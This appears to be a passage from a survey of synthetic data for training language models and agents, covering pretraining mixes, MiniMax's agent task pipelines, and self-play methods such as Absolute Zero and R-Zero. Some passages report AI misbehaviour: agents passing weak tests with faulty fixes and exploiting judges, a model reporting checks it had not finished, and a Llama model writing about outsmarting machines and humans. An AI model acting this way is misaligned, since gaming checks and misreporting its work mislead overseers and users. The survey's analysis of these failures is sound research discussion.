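NVIDIA uses synthetic text throughout pretraining. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them used for each token, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered and synthetic web text together made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. The mix also included questions and answers of the kind that developers normally save for fine-tuning. *EngGPT2* (2026), which reuses an earlier NVIDIA collection of this type, reports that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models wrote much of it, including multiple-choice science questions with step-by-step solutions. Anyone who publishes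 a model trained on that collection must also follow the licence terms of Qwen and DeepSeek.

The Korean company SKT describes a similar approach in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), using stronger open models to write new synthetic data and adding instruction-style examples late in pretraining.

The French company Pleias made SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus of 80 billion tokens. In the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, SYNTH scored 10.03, below both filtered web text (11.82) and the best human-written collection (13.77). This fits the finding that synthetic text works better in a mixture. However, the test used short training runs and had models complete text, which may not suit a corpus meant to replace several stages of training at once.

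Microsoft's phi models had popularised synthetic textbooks, but its Microsoft AI division took the opposite approach with a later model. According to the division's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the developers used no text written by language models in 30 trillion tokens of pretraining or 3.55 trillion of midtraining. They used no open training datasets, and they tried to remove model-written text from the web pages they collected, using a detection model and a manual search for sites full of AI-generated material.

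Their main reason is that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". They accept that imitating another model is faster, but believe it makes a model less robust and harder to steer during long reinforcement learning. The finished model's strong results don't test this design principle.

Despite the exclusion, Microsoft AI used language models to grade pages and decide which sections to keep, but did not let them add any words. Where it was short of good material, it repeated what it had. The model trained on the mathematics text 5.28 times on average, and the developers capped every dataset at eight passes. After pretraining, the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, so it did eventually train on model-written text.

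Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at the American company Arcee AI, contrasts the NVIDIA and Microsoft recipes in his talk *The Base Model is Dead* (2026). He favours synthetic data and reports using rephrased text on a large scale for Arcee's Trinity Large, but treats the question as unsettled. He also points out that both recipes use a smaller share of general web text than older models did. That share was about 85% for GPT-3 and 15% for Microsoft's model, whose training mix was more than half code.

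### What a developer's report can prove

MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, so a model can become very good at reasoning without synthetic text in pretraining. Nemotron 3 Ultra is also a strong model, so a large amount of synthetic text doesn't necessarily harm a model. These results don't show which choice is better, because the models also differ in size, architecture and post-training. To find out, a developer would have to train the same large model twice, once with synthetic text and once without, which is expensive.

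NVIDIA did run smaller tests in which it added particular synthetic datasets to a partly trained model:

| Added data | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions modelled on public benchmarks | GPQA (graduate science) | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| The same questions | Average on code | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| The same questions | Average on mathematics | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Questions about facts in Wikipedia | SimpleQA, as multiple choice | 40.2 | 50.2 |
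| Legal texts and exercises | LegalBench | 64.6 | 74.7 |

These experiments isolate the effect of the data much better than comparing finished models does. But the largest gains came on benchmarks that resemble the added data. NVIDIA generated the first set from the training questions, but not the test questions, of many public benchmarks, and one of the legal datasets has LegalBench in its name. Some of the improvement probably comes from practice with a type of question, which is less useful if users don't ask that type.

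Results from small models can also be misleading about larger ones. Microsoft AI compared a mix heavy in science and mathematics with one heavy in code. Small models did better on a science test when trained on the first mix. But when the developers trained models with 23 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens of each mix, the model trained on the code-heavy mix overtook the other about halfway through. They suspect the cause was two sources of good but repetitive science text, which made up 11.8% of the first mix and 0.3% of the second. None of this text was synthetic, but rewritten text tends to be repetitive too. Kang and colleagues tested models only up to 3 billion parameters, and Niklaus and colleagues only up to 6.2 billion, so the same reversal could occur at sizes neither group tested.

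### What rewriting costs

The Porsche example shows how easily a small model introduces errors. A wrong answer about the cooling area of a car part would hardly change a model's loss or benchmark scores, so neither experiment gives much evidence of how many false statements a student learns this way. Moonshot AI's check on meaning should catch some of them, but it takes extra computation for every passage.

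Rewriting models can also produce repetitive text. Niklaus and colleagues had several models turn web pages into mathematics problems and looked at 10,000 outputs from each. Of Qwen3's outputs, 7,619 began with "Problem:", while SmolLM2, a model from Hugging Face, used 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, every Qwen3 output had a separate problem and solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Yet SmolLM2's text was the better training data, with an average score of 16.55 across the four formats compared with 14.49 for Qwen3's. Variety seems to matter more than tidiness in pretraining, though SmolLM2's own training had included rewriting exercises, which may also have helped.

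The cost of generation depends mostly on the size of the writer. Niklaus and colleagues give these figures for four synthetic datasets:

| Dataset | Writer | Tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia (textbook style) | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 |
| SYNTH | Specially fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 4,000 |
| REWIRE (rewritten web pages) | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | About 352,000 |
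| FinePhrase (the team's own rewrites) | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | About 14,700 |

REWIRE used about 24 times as much compute as FinePhrase and produced less text. It also scored lower, at 13.49, while the best part of FinePhrase scored 17.18 when mixed with filtered web text.

The speed-up of 5 to 10 times in the Meta experiment doesn't count the computation needed to write the synthetic text. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses about two operations per parameter to write a token, and training uses about six per parameter for each token. If one third of the mix is synthetic, training a 1-billion-parameter model on three tokens takes about 18 billion operations, and having a 7-billion-parameter model write one of them takes another 14 billion. That would reduce the speed-up to roughly 3 to 6 times, not counting the computation needed to read the original pages. For a model the size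 of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the same writing would add less than 2% to the training computation. A developer can also reuse the text to train the next model.

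## MiniMax-M2: building tasks and test environments for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. It runs commands, edits files, searches the web or fills in spreadsheets, reads the result of each action and chooses the next one. To train an agent by reinforcement learning, developers need a task, an environment (software that responds to the model's actions) and a verifier that checks whether the model succeeded.

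Little of this already exists. Meituan, the Chinese delivery company that develops the LongCat models, notes in its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) that long sequences of tool use are extremely scarce in ordinary text. Companies have plenty of suitable software and data, but *Synthesis Through Simulation* (Ghosh, 2026) notes that business and legal restrictions make most of it unavailable. Programming is the main exception, because public code often comes with tests.

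The Chinese company MiniMax started from this exception. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) covers three versions of a model, M2, M2.5 and M2.7. The model has 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active for each token. MiniMax credits most of the series' practical ability to post-training, much of it on tasks that AI agents helped to build.

### From a bug fix to a training task

Programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub propose changes through pull requests, which often include a description of the problem, the new code and some tests. Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but a bug adds a charge to orders of exactly $50. A programmer fixes the bug and adds a test for it. MiniMax's pipeline would turn this into a task as follows:

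1. A program collects pull requests from public projects with permissive licences. It keeps those that the project accepted and that have relevant tests.
2. An agent builds a Docker environment, a self-contained copy of the project with all the software it needs to run. The agent writes build instructions, runs them, reads the errors and tries again. This is less reliable for languages such as Java, Rust and C++ than for Python.
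3. The pipeline picks out two groups of tests. The test of a $50 order fails before the fix and passes after it ("fail-to-pass"). Tests of $40 and $60 orders pass both times ("pass-to-pass"). The task is valid only if the programmer's own fix passes them all.
4. A model compares the problem description with the tests and adds missing information, since a test may require something that the description never mentions.
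5. The model in training gets the description and the faulty code, and tries to repair it. It succeeds if both groups of tests pass. The pass-to-pass tests would catch a "repair" that made delivery free for everyone.

When a pull request adds a feature, tests of that feature can't run on the old code, so MiniMax uses only the newly added tests. When a pull request makes the program faster, the tests must show a stable difference in speed.

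MiniMax also makes several tasks from one pull request. It can insert more bugs, merge neighbouring changes into a longer repair, or have the model write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The tasks cover more than ten programming languages, but MiniMax does not publish the number of tasks.

For command-line tasks, the team started with questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. An agent built an environment and a test for each question, then repaired both until the test worked. Another step removed hints, such as file paths, from the instructions. The team then discarded the easiest tasks and favoured versions that a reference model rarely solved, for the same reason that Autodata adjusts difficulty to the solver.

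For fine-tuning, MiniMax used rejection sampling, with different checks for each type of task. The reinforcement learning that followed mainly rewarded success at the task. It also rewarded finishing quickly and penalized malformed tool calls. The tasks became harder over several stages, and the share of coding and agent work grew.

Agent attempts take anywhere from seconds to hours. If training used whichever attempts finished first, the early batches would contain mostly short, easy tasks and the later ones mostly hard tasks, making learning unstable. Waiting for every attempt in order would leave chips idle. MiniMax compromises by taking finished attempts in any order, but only from about the first 30% of the queue.

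### Work that has no test suite

No existing tests cover an application that a model builds from scratch. For these tasks, experts write templates and rubrics, and models expand the templates into many requests. A second agent opens each finished application in a browser, clicks its buttons and fills in its forms. It rejects any application that won't start and grades the rest on function and appearance.

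The experts also wrote detailed instructions for the models that generated the fine-tuning attempts, such as to avoid overusing gradient backgrounds. MiniMax removed parts of these instructions before training so that the student would learn to follow the removed parts by default. Anthropic similarly removed the instruction that had made Claude reason about its values.

For spreadsheet tasks, the pipeline produces the answer before the question. An agent performs a series of operations on a real workbook, and a model then writes a question whose answer is in the resulting workbook. A program grades each attempt nearly as exactly as a software test would, by recalculating the formulas and comparing the cell values with the correct ones.

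For web search tasks, a model rewrites a simple question several times, hiding the names in it until weaker agents can't answer. The question might describe a company by its home city and the year of a merger. MiniMax accepts an attempt only if evidence the agent retrieved supports the answer, so reciting it from memory doesn't count.

Reports, memos and slides have no single right answer, so MiniMax evaluates them with rubrics and judge models. It also checks for invented data and, for slides, uses a model that looks at the rendered pages. These checks can be exploited in the same way as the judges of medical answers described earlier.

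MiniMax fine-tuned the student model on attempts at office and search tasks written by several stronger models, so this part of the training was distillation. MiniMax also varied the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools, so that the student would not depend on a single one.

### What the scores show

The best rival in this table is the highest scorer among Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

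| Benchmark | M2.5 | M2.7 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing code) | 55.4 | 56.2 | 57.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 51.7 | 57.0 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole project, MiniMax's own test) | 26.6 | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 76.3 | 77.8 | 85.9 |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 35.0 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Finance Modeling Pro (spreadsheets, MiniMax's own test) | 33.8 | 57.0 | 75.3 |
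| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 85.2 | 81.8 | 91.2 |

MiniMax observes that scores rose most where it had added new kinds of tasks. This is consistent with the tasks causing the gains, but the company also changed other parts of training and did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the data.

Some of the 15-point gain on GDPval-AA, the office-work test, may come from training on the test's own tasks. MiniMax built its office tasks around a selection of tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, and kept that selection in the training data. GDPval-AA uses the same public dataset.

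### M2.7's part in its own development

MiniMax also used M2.7 to work on its own training. In its post about the model, MiniMax describes a typical day in its reinforcement learning team. A researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which reviews the literature, prepares the data and launches the experiment. The agent then monitors the run, reads the logs, fixes code and adjusts settings. Researchers choose the goals, plan the experiments, review the results and make the major decisions. An internal version of M2.7 wrote all the code for the harness that the agent works in.

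MiniMax says the agent handles 30% to 50% of the team's daily workload. If that share took no time and the rest took as long as before, the team would work about 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller, since people have to review the agent's work and training runs still take time.

In a separate experiment, M2.7 improved a harness for programming tasks over more than 100 rounds without human help. In each round it analyzed failed attempts, changed the harness, ran an evaluation and decided whether to keep the change. It found better settings for sampling answers, wrote more specific working instructions and added a check for agents stuck in a loop. Performance on MiniMax's internal evaluations rose by 30%.

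As Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, both figures are internal measurements. MiniMax does not specify whether the 30% is relative or in percentage points, or whether it measured the gain on the same tasks that were used to choose the changes. If it did, the result is probably too high, as with the outer loop in Autodata. The experiment also improved only the software around a model, not the model's parameters.

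MLE Bench Lite, a public benchmark of 22 machine-learning competitions that can each be run on a single chip, provides firmer evidence of M2.7's skill at this kind of work. M2.7 had 24 hours per run to improve its entries, using notes and criticism that it wrote after each round. It won medals in 66.6% of the competitions on average over three runs, compared with 51.5% for M2.5 and 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. But training a small model for a competition is much easier than developing a large one.

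### LongCat: invented tools and databases

MiniMax usually starts from real code, workbooks or documents, but Meituan's pipeline for LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, a 560-billion-parameter model, can start from only a short description of a field of work. Models design a set of tools and a database for the field, then write the code. Unit tests (small tests of individual functions) and a debugging agent check that the code works, and more than 95% of the designs become working tools. The pipeline has produced tools for over 20 fields, with more than 60 tools in each.

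For a travel agency, the tools might look up a booking, check the fare rules, cancel the trip and issue a refund. The pipeline selects a chain of tools like this, fills the database with the records the chain needs, and has a model write a matching request, a customer profile and a rubric. Because the chain already works, the task must have a solution. For some of the training data, a program also runs the agent's actions and checks the final state of the database, in this case whether the booking was cancelled and the refund issued.

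Adding tools to an environment makes its tasks harder, but adding them at random can break the environment. If a new tool depends on a record that doesn't exist, a correct series of actions may fail, and training then discourages those actions. Meituan's pipeline therefore adds a tool only when everything it depends on is already in place. The team trained on more than 10,000 environments, with up to 32,000 running at once on about 400 machines.

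Simulated customers and tools tend to cause fewer problems than real ones. Meituan's researchers added unclear requests, failing tools and incomplete results to some of the training, but kept each task solvable. They then tested the model on two tool-use benchmarks with and without such problems.

| Training | VitaBench | VitaBench, disturbed | τ²-Bench | τ²-Bench, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
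| Without disturbances | 28.6 | 13.3 | 87.1 | 62.2 |
| With disturbances | 29.3 | 20.5 | 88.2 | 67.1 |

The model trained in environments without disturbances lost more than half of its VitaBench score when disturbances were added. Training with disturbances recovered some of that loss without lowering the score under normal conditions. However, the model trained this way still lost 21 points on τ²-Bench. The disturbances were also simulated, so real customers could cause other problems.

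Makers of business software are building similar simulations. ServiceNow's version, described in *AutoSynthData* (Esakkiraja, 2026), generates training data for agents that work inside companies. SAP has released a method that Ghosh describes. An agent fills a simulated company system with records through the system's ordinary functions, so the system rejects any record that breaks its rules. All the records in ten environments were valid, but their individual values followed realistic patterns less closely, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1.

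### VADE: the answer comes before the question

Financial and legal analysis is harder to check than a refund. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds such analysis tasks from company filings, court documents and other public sources. Its agents write and check the answer first.

One task is to determine whether a 33% rise in the money that SouthState, an American bank, had set aside for bad loans between December 2024 and June 2025 means that its loans had become riskier. It does not necessarily mean that, because the bank's total lending grew by 39% over the same period, so the reserve fell from 1.37% to 1.31% of lending.

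To build a task like this, one agent collects quotations from the sources and writes a full analysis. Ordinary code checks that every quotation appears word for word in its source and recalculates all the arithmetic. A second agent receives the quotations without the conclusions and must reach the same results. A third compares the two analyses and checks the evidence again for mistakes they might share. After these checks, an agent writes the question and lists the values a correct answer must contain and the errors that make an answer fail. In the SouthState task, an answer fails if it claims that the bank's acquisitions caused the increase, since the sources don't establish this. Three of the six models tested made that claim.

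The finance run turned 96,524 files into 1,000 tasks, and a smaller run produced 372 tasks in law. Two reviewers with finance backgrounds examined 186 of the finance tasks and found serious problems in 12 (6.5%), nine of which had unfair scoring. Their review is better evidence of quality than agreement between the agents, because most of the agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could misread a document in the same way.

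With all this checking, the median task took 24.4 million tokens to build. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would take about 24 billion tokens, more than five times the size of R1's entire fine-tuning set.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on successful attempts at 400 of the finance tasks. On 75 other tasks, the number of fully correct answers rose from 5 to 16. The model's score on an outside test, Finance Agent Benchmark v2, rose from 29.6% to 51.9%, though judging by the percentages, the test apparently had only 27 questions. On another outside test, FrontierFinance, its score rose only from 0% to 4%. Because the team tested the same model before and after training, these results isolate the effect of the training better than MiniMax's comparison of successive versions.

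Building tasks may also require a better model than solving them does. Qwen3.8-27B passed 34% of the finance tasks, close to Claude Opus 5's 38%. But when the team had it redo the 81 steps that went into building one task, only 27 of its outputs were usable without changes, compared with 57 in the original run. In some steps it explained away a conflict it had noticed or reported checks it had not finished. The test covered only one task, but these faults are serious in a model that is supposed to check data.

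### Checks that reward the wrong work

A software test checks only the cases that someone included. If the online shop had no test for small orders, a model could make all delivery free and still pass. If this were the only attempt in its group to pass, GRPO would strongly reinforce the faulty change. Requiring the programmer's own fix to pass does not prevent this, because it shows only that the tests accept one correct solution. MiniMax does not report how often its tests accept wrong solutions.

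In search tasks, an agent can take a different shortcut by guessing the answer after confirming only some of the clues. For its fine-tuning data, Meituan keeps only attempts in which the agent checked every condition in the question. It also has agents look for other answers that fit, because an agent that found a second right answer would otherwise be penalised. MiniMax requires retrieved evidence for a similar reason, but a program can't easily detect whether an agent relied on a page or only opened it.

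### Tasks written by human experts

Developers can also pay experts to write the tasks. *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), by Mercor, a company that sells such work, describes reinforcement learning on 1,928 expert-written tasks in consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Each task takes place in a simulated company with dozens of documents, a chat server and email. Mercor reports that this training raised the share of tasks a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model solved on its first attempt from 16.11% to 27.29% on Mercor's own benchmark. None of the benchmark's 480 tasks shared a simulated company or a prompt with the training set.

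The software had faults despite the expert writing. The PowerPoint tool returned an empty result even when it had worked, and the PDF reader scrambled tables. Repairing problems like these and making the harness more forgiving raised a smaller model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69% before any training. Mercor also found that the model struggled to learn tasks graded by comparing files before and after its work, until the team replaced the program that made the comparison. A developer who measured only the final score could easily mistake the gains from such repairs for better reasoning.

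Another data company, Surge AI, built a simulated customer-support organisation with 23 tools and over 2,500 records. In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report that models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer than 30% of the simulation's tasks when an answer had to meet every expert-written criterion.

Neither company compared its tasks with an equal number of synthetic ones. Training on VADE's 400 tasks raised one model's score by 15 points on VADE's own test, and training on Mercor's 1,928 tasks raised another model's score by 11 points on Mercor's own test. These gains can't be compared directly because the models, tests and training methods all differed. The synthetic pipelines still rely on experts. MiniMax's specialists write the templates and rubrics for its application tasks, and VADE takes its task categories and grading methods from benchmarks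 that finance and legal professionals wrote.

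## Absolute Zero: a model that sets and solves its own problems

MiniMax and the other developers of agent tasks mostly start from human material such as bug fixes, workbooks and company filings. Absolute Zero, a method from May 2025, starts with almost none. One model invents small programming problems and solves them, and ordinary Python software works out the right answers. This is a form of self-play, the approach behind game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way slightly outscored similar models trained on thousands of human-made questions. Later systems have tried self-play in subjects where Python can't check the answers, but their gains often stop after a few rounds.

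### Three kinds of problem from one program

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, build every problem from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The model has to work out whichever part is missing. In one of their examples, the program sorts a list of numbers, multiplies the smallest by the length of the list, the next by one less and so on, then adds up the results. For the list [1, 2, 2, 3] it gives 1×4 + 2×3 + 2×2 + 3×1 = 17. The same program can illustrate all three kinds of problem:

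- **Deduction.** The model sees the program and an input, say [3, 1, 2], and predicts the output. The sorted list is 1, 2, 3, so the answer is 1×3 + 2×2 + 3×1 = 10.
- **Abduction.** The model sees the program and the output 10, and looks for an input that produces it. Python runs the program on the model's answer and accepts any input that gives 10. The list [3, 1, 2] works, and so does the one-number list [10].
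- **Induction.** The model sees some inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and writes the program. Python also tests it on pairs that the model hasn't seen, so a program that merely lists the known answers fails.

In the original induction example, the description spelled out the whole calculation, so the model only had to turn it into code. While checking its program by hand, the model made arithmetic errors and decided that some of the given outputs were wrong, but the program was correct. As with R1-Zero, the reward for solving a problem depends on the answer, not the reasoning.

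To set a deduction or abduction problem, the model looks at six earlier problems and writes a different program with an input. Python runs the program twice, records the output, and rejects the program if it crashes, uses forbidden modules or gives a different output the second time. For an induction problem, the model takes an existing program and writes a set of inputs and a description of the program. The whole collection grew from one seed program that returns its input.

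### The reward for setting a good problem

The model also earns a reward for the problems it sets, which Zhao and colleagues call a learnability reward. It attempts each new problem eight times, and the reward is zero if it always or never succeeds. Otherwise, the reward is one minus the success rate. Six successes give 1 − 6/8 = 0.25, while a single success gives the highest reward, 0.875. This encourages the model to set the hardest problems that it can still occasionally solve.

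That is harder than ideal, because models learn the most from problems of medium difficulty. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a later self-play method from Meta, uses a reward that peaks when half the attempts succeed.

| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero's reward | SPICE's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
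| 8 | 0 | 0.04 |

SPICE tested both rewards in its own system with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model averaged 48.2 on mathematics and 30.8 on general reasoning with Absolute Zero's reward, and 50.6 and 35.0 with SPICE's. Lucky guesses may explain part of the difference. Many of SPICE's questions are multiple-choice with four options, so a model that guesses blindly is right about a quarter of the time. Absolute Zero's reward is higher for such a question than for one the model solves half the time.

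In Absolute Zero, rewarding the model for setting good problems made only a modest difference. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.8 when trained both to set and to solve problems, and 45.4 when trained only to solve them. Restricting training to deduction problems lowered the average more, to 43.3.

### How large the gains were

The table compares models with 7 billion parameters. ORZ and AceCoder are earlier models trained by reinforcement learning on human-made questions.

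| Model | Starting model | Human-made questions | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, untrained | – | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| AceCoder | Qwen2.5 Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5, untrained | – | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| ORZ | Qwen2.5 | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

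The best Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points above ORZ, the best earlier model. But the two started from different versions of Qwen, and when both started from the ordinary version, ORZ led by the same margin. Absolute Zero's lead is also small for a test in which each model answered each question only once. ORZ would have matched its score with six or seven more correct answers on the 60 AIME questions.

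The improvement in mathematics is more impressive, since the model had trained only on problems about programs. Its mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, while models trained on human-made coding questions gained an average of 0.65 points. Some of the gain probably came from ability that the starting model already had but didn't show. For example, the 14-billion-parameter Coder model scored only 20.2 on mathematics before training, which was lower than the 7-billion-parameter one, but it scored 43.0 afterwards.

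The Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved on their own starting overall scores by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models benefit more. But when the SPICE team ran Absolute Zero's published code on newer Qwen3 models, with a different set of tests, the 4-billion-parameter model gained more (4.9 points) than the 8-billion-parameter one (3.5). The trend may therefore depend on how much room each starting model has to improve.

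### A worrying passage from a Llama model

Llama 3.1 8B improved less, from 16.0 to 19.2. Some of its reasoning was also disturbing. At step 132, while planning a deliberately convoluted program, it wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report seeing several.

The model's instructions had asked for a difficult problem in the style of an IQ test, and its reward was highest for problems that the solver usually failed. It may have been dramatising the assignment, so the passage is weak evidence of a hostile goal. The practical concern is that no person chooses the problems in self-play, so people have fewer chances to notice if training goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need oversight, and say they did not address how to manage them safely.

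### What "zero data" leaves out

The "zero" refers only to questions and answers added after pretraining. Unlike AlphaZero, Qwen had already trained on a vast amount of human text and code. The result depends heavily on that training. The same procedure improved Llama 3.1 8B by 3.2 points and the slightly smaller Qwen Coder by 10.2.

Python determines the correct answers by running the programs. The model can incorrectly predict what its own program does, but that mistake never becomes a training label, because Python's output is correct by definition. People also designed the three kinds of problem and wrote the instructions, which suggest techniques such as recursion and dynamic programming.

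### When wrong answers become labels

Most subjects have no tool like Python that can check an answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a majority vote, as Shafayat and colleagues had done for existing problems. The method starts with two copies of the same model. One writes mathematics questions, and the other, the solver, answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the label. The team keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label, trains the solver on them with GRPO, and begins another round.

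The table follows a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Two outside models, GPT-4o and Gemini, judged how many of the labels were right.

| Round | Mathematics score | Labels right, according to GPT-4o | Labels right, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% |

Nearly all the gain came in the first round, and by the fourth the model was getting worse. The true accuracy is uncertain because the two judges checked different samples and their figures differ by 8 to 14 points, but both sets of figures fall steeply. The questions had become harder, and the solver's votes on hard questions were less reliable.

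A wrong label can then reinforce itself. Suppose the solver gives the same wrong answer five times, the right answer three times and two other answers once each. The wrong answer wins the vote, so training makes it more likely and the right answer less likely. If the question comes up again, the wrong answer will probably win by more. The question writer's reward adds to the problem because it peaks when half the answers agree, and ambiguous questions also tend to split the vote.

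Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round, when Gemini judged 71% of its labels right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when that figure was only 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on its own output also made the model less varied.

Two safeguards against bad labels helped. The first, removing questions with too much or too little agreement, helped most outside mathematics, where the average was 31.2 with this filter and 26.7 without it. The second was using separate models for the two roles. When one model filled both roles, its label accuracy fell from 63% in the first round to 33% in the third, and its score peaked after the first round.

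R-Zero may be more useful as preparation for training on human-made data. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.0 after training on labelled mathematics problems alone, and 51.3 when two rounds of R-Zero came first. With a third round, it scored only 49.6.

For code, a formal verifier is a stronger remedy. It proves that a program meets a written specification for every permitted input, not just the tested ones. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) mentions Propose, Solve, Verify, a system by Wilf and colleagues that brings formal checking into self-play. If the verifier is sound, a program that fails its specification can't earn a reward there. But a proof doesn't show that the specification was worth meeting, and a model could set one so loose that a useless program satisfies it.

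### When the problems repeat

A model that earns a high reward for one problem may write many more like it. To discourage this, R-Zero groups similarly worded questions in each batch and lowers their reward in proportion to the size of the group. If a quarter of the batch is nearly the same question, each copy's reward drops by 0.25. Removing this penalty lowered the mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8. The penalty depends only on shared wording within a batch, so it can miss a reworded problem or one repeated in a later batch.

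Absolute Zero's main defence is to show the model earlier problems and ask for something different. When the team used a fixed prompt without these examples, the average fell by 3 points. Several more ambitious ideas didn't help:

- Extra rewards for unusual or complex programs made no clear difference.
- Requiring new programs to build on earlier ones often produced a program that simply returned the earlier one's result.
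- Drawing the examples mainly from recent problems showed signs of collapse.

### When the space of tasks is too small

Absolute Zero's problems vary, but only within a narrow range of short Python programs with no randomness, dates, files or network access. On tests resembling these problems, the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones kept improving. Zhao and colleagues also tried starting from problems on LeetCode, a programming practice website, instead of the model's own. Coding scores rose faster at first but levelled off at about the same level.

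SPICE widens the range of questions by using 20,000 web documents. The model reads a passage and writes a question with an answer taken from it, then has to answer the question without seeing the passage. Early in training, it read a text about the scale of the solar system and asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the text states. By step 480, it was using the same text to ask how far an alien planet with perfect solar eclipses was from its star, given the star's size and the size and distance of the planet's moon. The answer, about 149.6 million kilometres, was the text's figure for the Earth's distance from the Sun.

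With the documents, a 4-billion-parameter model reached an average of 43.9, compared with 40.7 without them. The kind of document also affected what the model learned:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematics only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Liu and colleagues report that their model improved steadily over 640 training steps with SPICE, whereas R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model declined between steps 45 and 60. The two methods count and use steps differently, and neither experiment used a model larger than 8 billion parameters. SPICE has no separate check that the model read the passage correctly, so some wrong labels probably remain.

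The SPICE paper argues that self-play without outside information inevitably stalls, because the question writer and the solver know the same things. R-Zero's decline fits this explanation, but the evidence doesn't show that stalling is inevitable. Absolute Zero uses no documents, and its larger models were still improving on some tests after 200 steps. Python gives them a source of correct answers, but not of facts about the world.

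*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-play to agents that search for information. One model writes questions, and another learns to answer them by searching. The answers come from retrieved text. The paper reports that these agents match or beat strong agents trained on human-made questions.

### Writing without a right answer

An essay or a piece of advice has no final answer to vote on. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, have one model write a request together with a short hint, and a second model answer the request with and without the hint. The first model's reward is based on how much the hint changes the second model's view of its original answer:

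reward = average over the answer's tokens of [log(probability without the hint) − log(probability with the hint)]

If the probability of a typical token falls from 0.50 to 0.40 once the model has seen the hint, the reward is log(0.50/0.40), or about 0.22. Penalties for long hints and repeated requests reduce this reward. The second model then learns to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint, so it can write similar answers without one. For this step, the team keeps only the half of the examples with the smaller changes, since a hint that changes the answer drastically may have revealed the solution.

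Training uses no verifier or judge model, and nothing checks that the hinted answer is better. A misleading hint can change an answer as much as a good one. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that hinted answers are usually better, but the formula can't establish this.

G-Zero's gains were small. Over two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3 8B and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Four of the seven scores came from a single instruction-following test. Qwen's mathematics average rose by 3 points in the first round and did not rise further in the second. On AlpacaEval 2, the test of ordinary user requests, Qwen's score fell slightly overall, from 8.9 to 8.5, while Llama's rose from 24.1 to 27.9. Two rounds are too few to show whether G-Zero avoids R-Zero's later decline.

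### Long tasks with saved checkpoints

It is hard to set a problem for an agent that works through software without knowing what the software allows. Explorer-Zero's proposer therefore explores the environment and carries out a task itself before writing the instructions. It saves the environment's final state, and often intermediate states too. The solver starts from the same initial state and succeeds if its changes match those in the saved states. Every accepted task is possible, since the proposer has already done it, and the check needs no judge model. If the instructions are vague, the solver might still fail by doing something reasonable that doesn't match the saved state.

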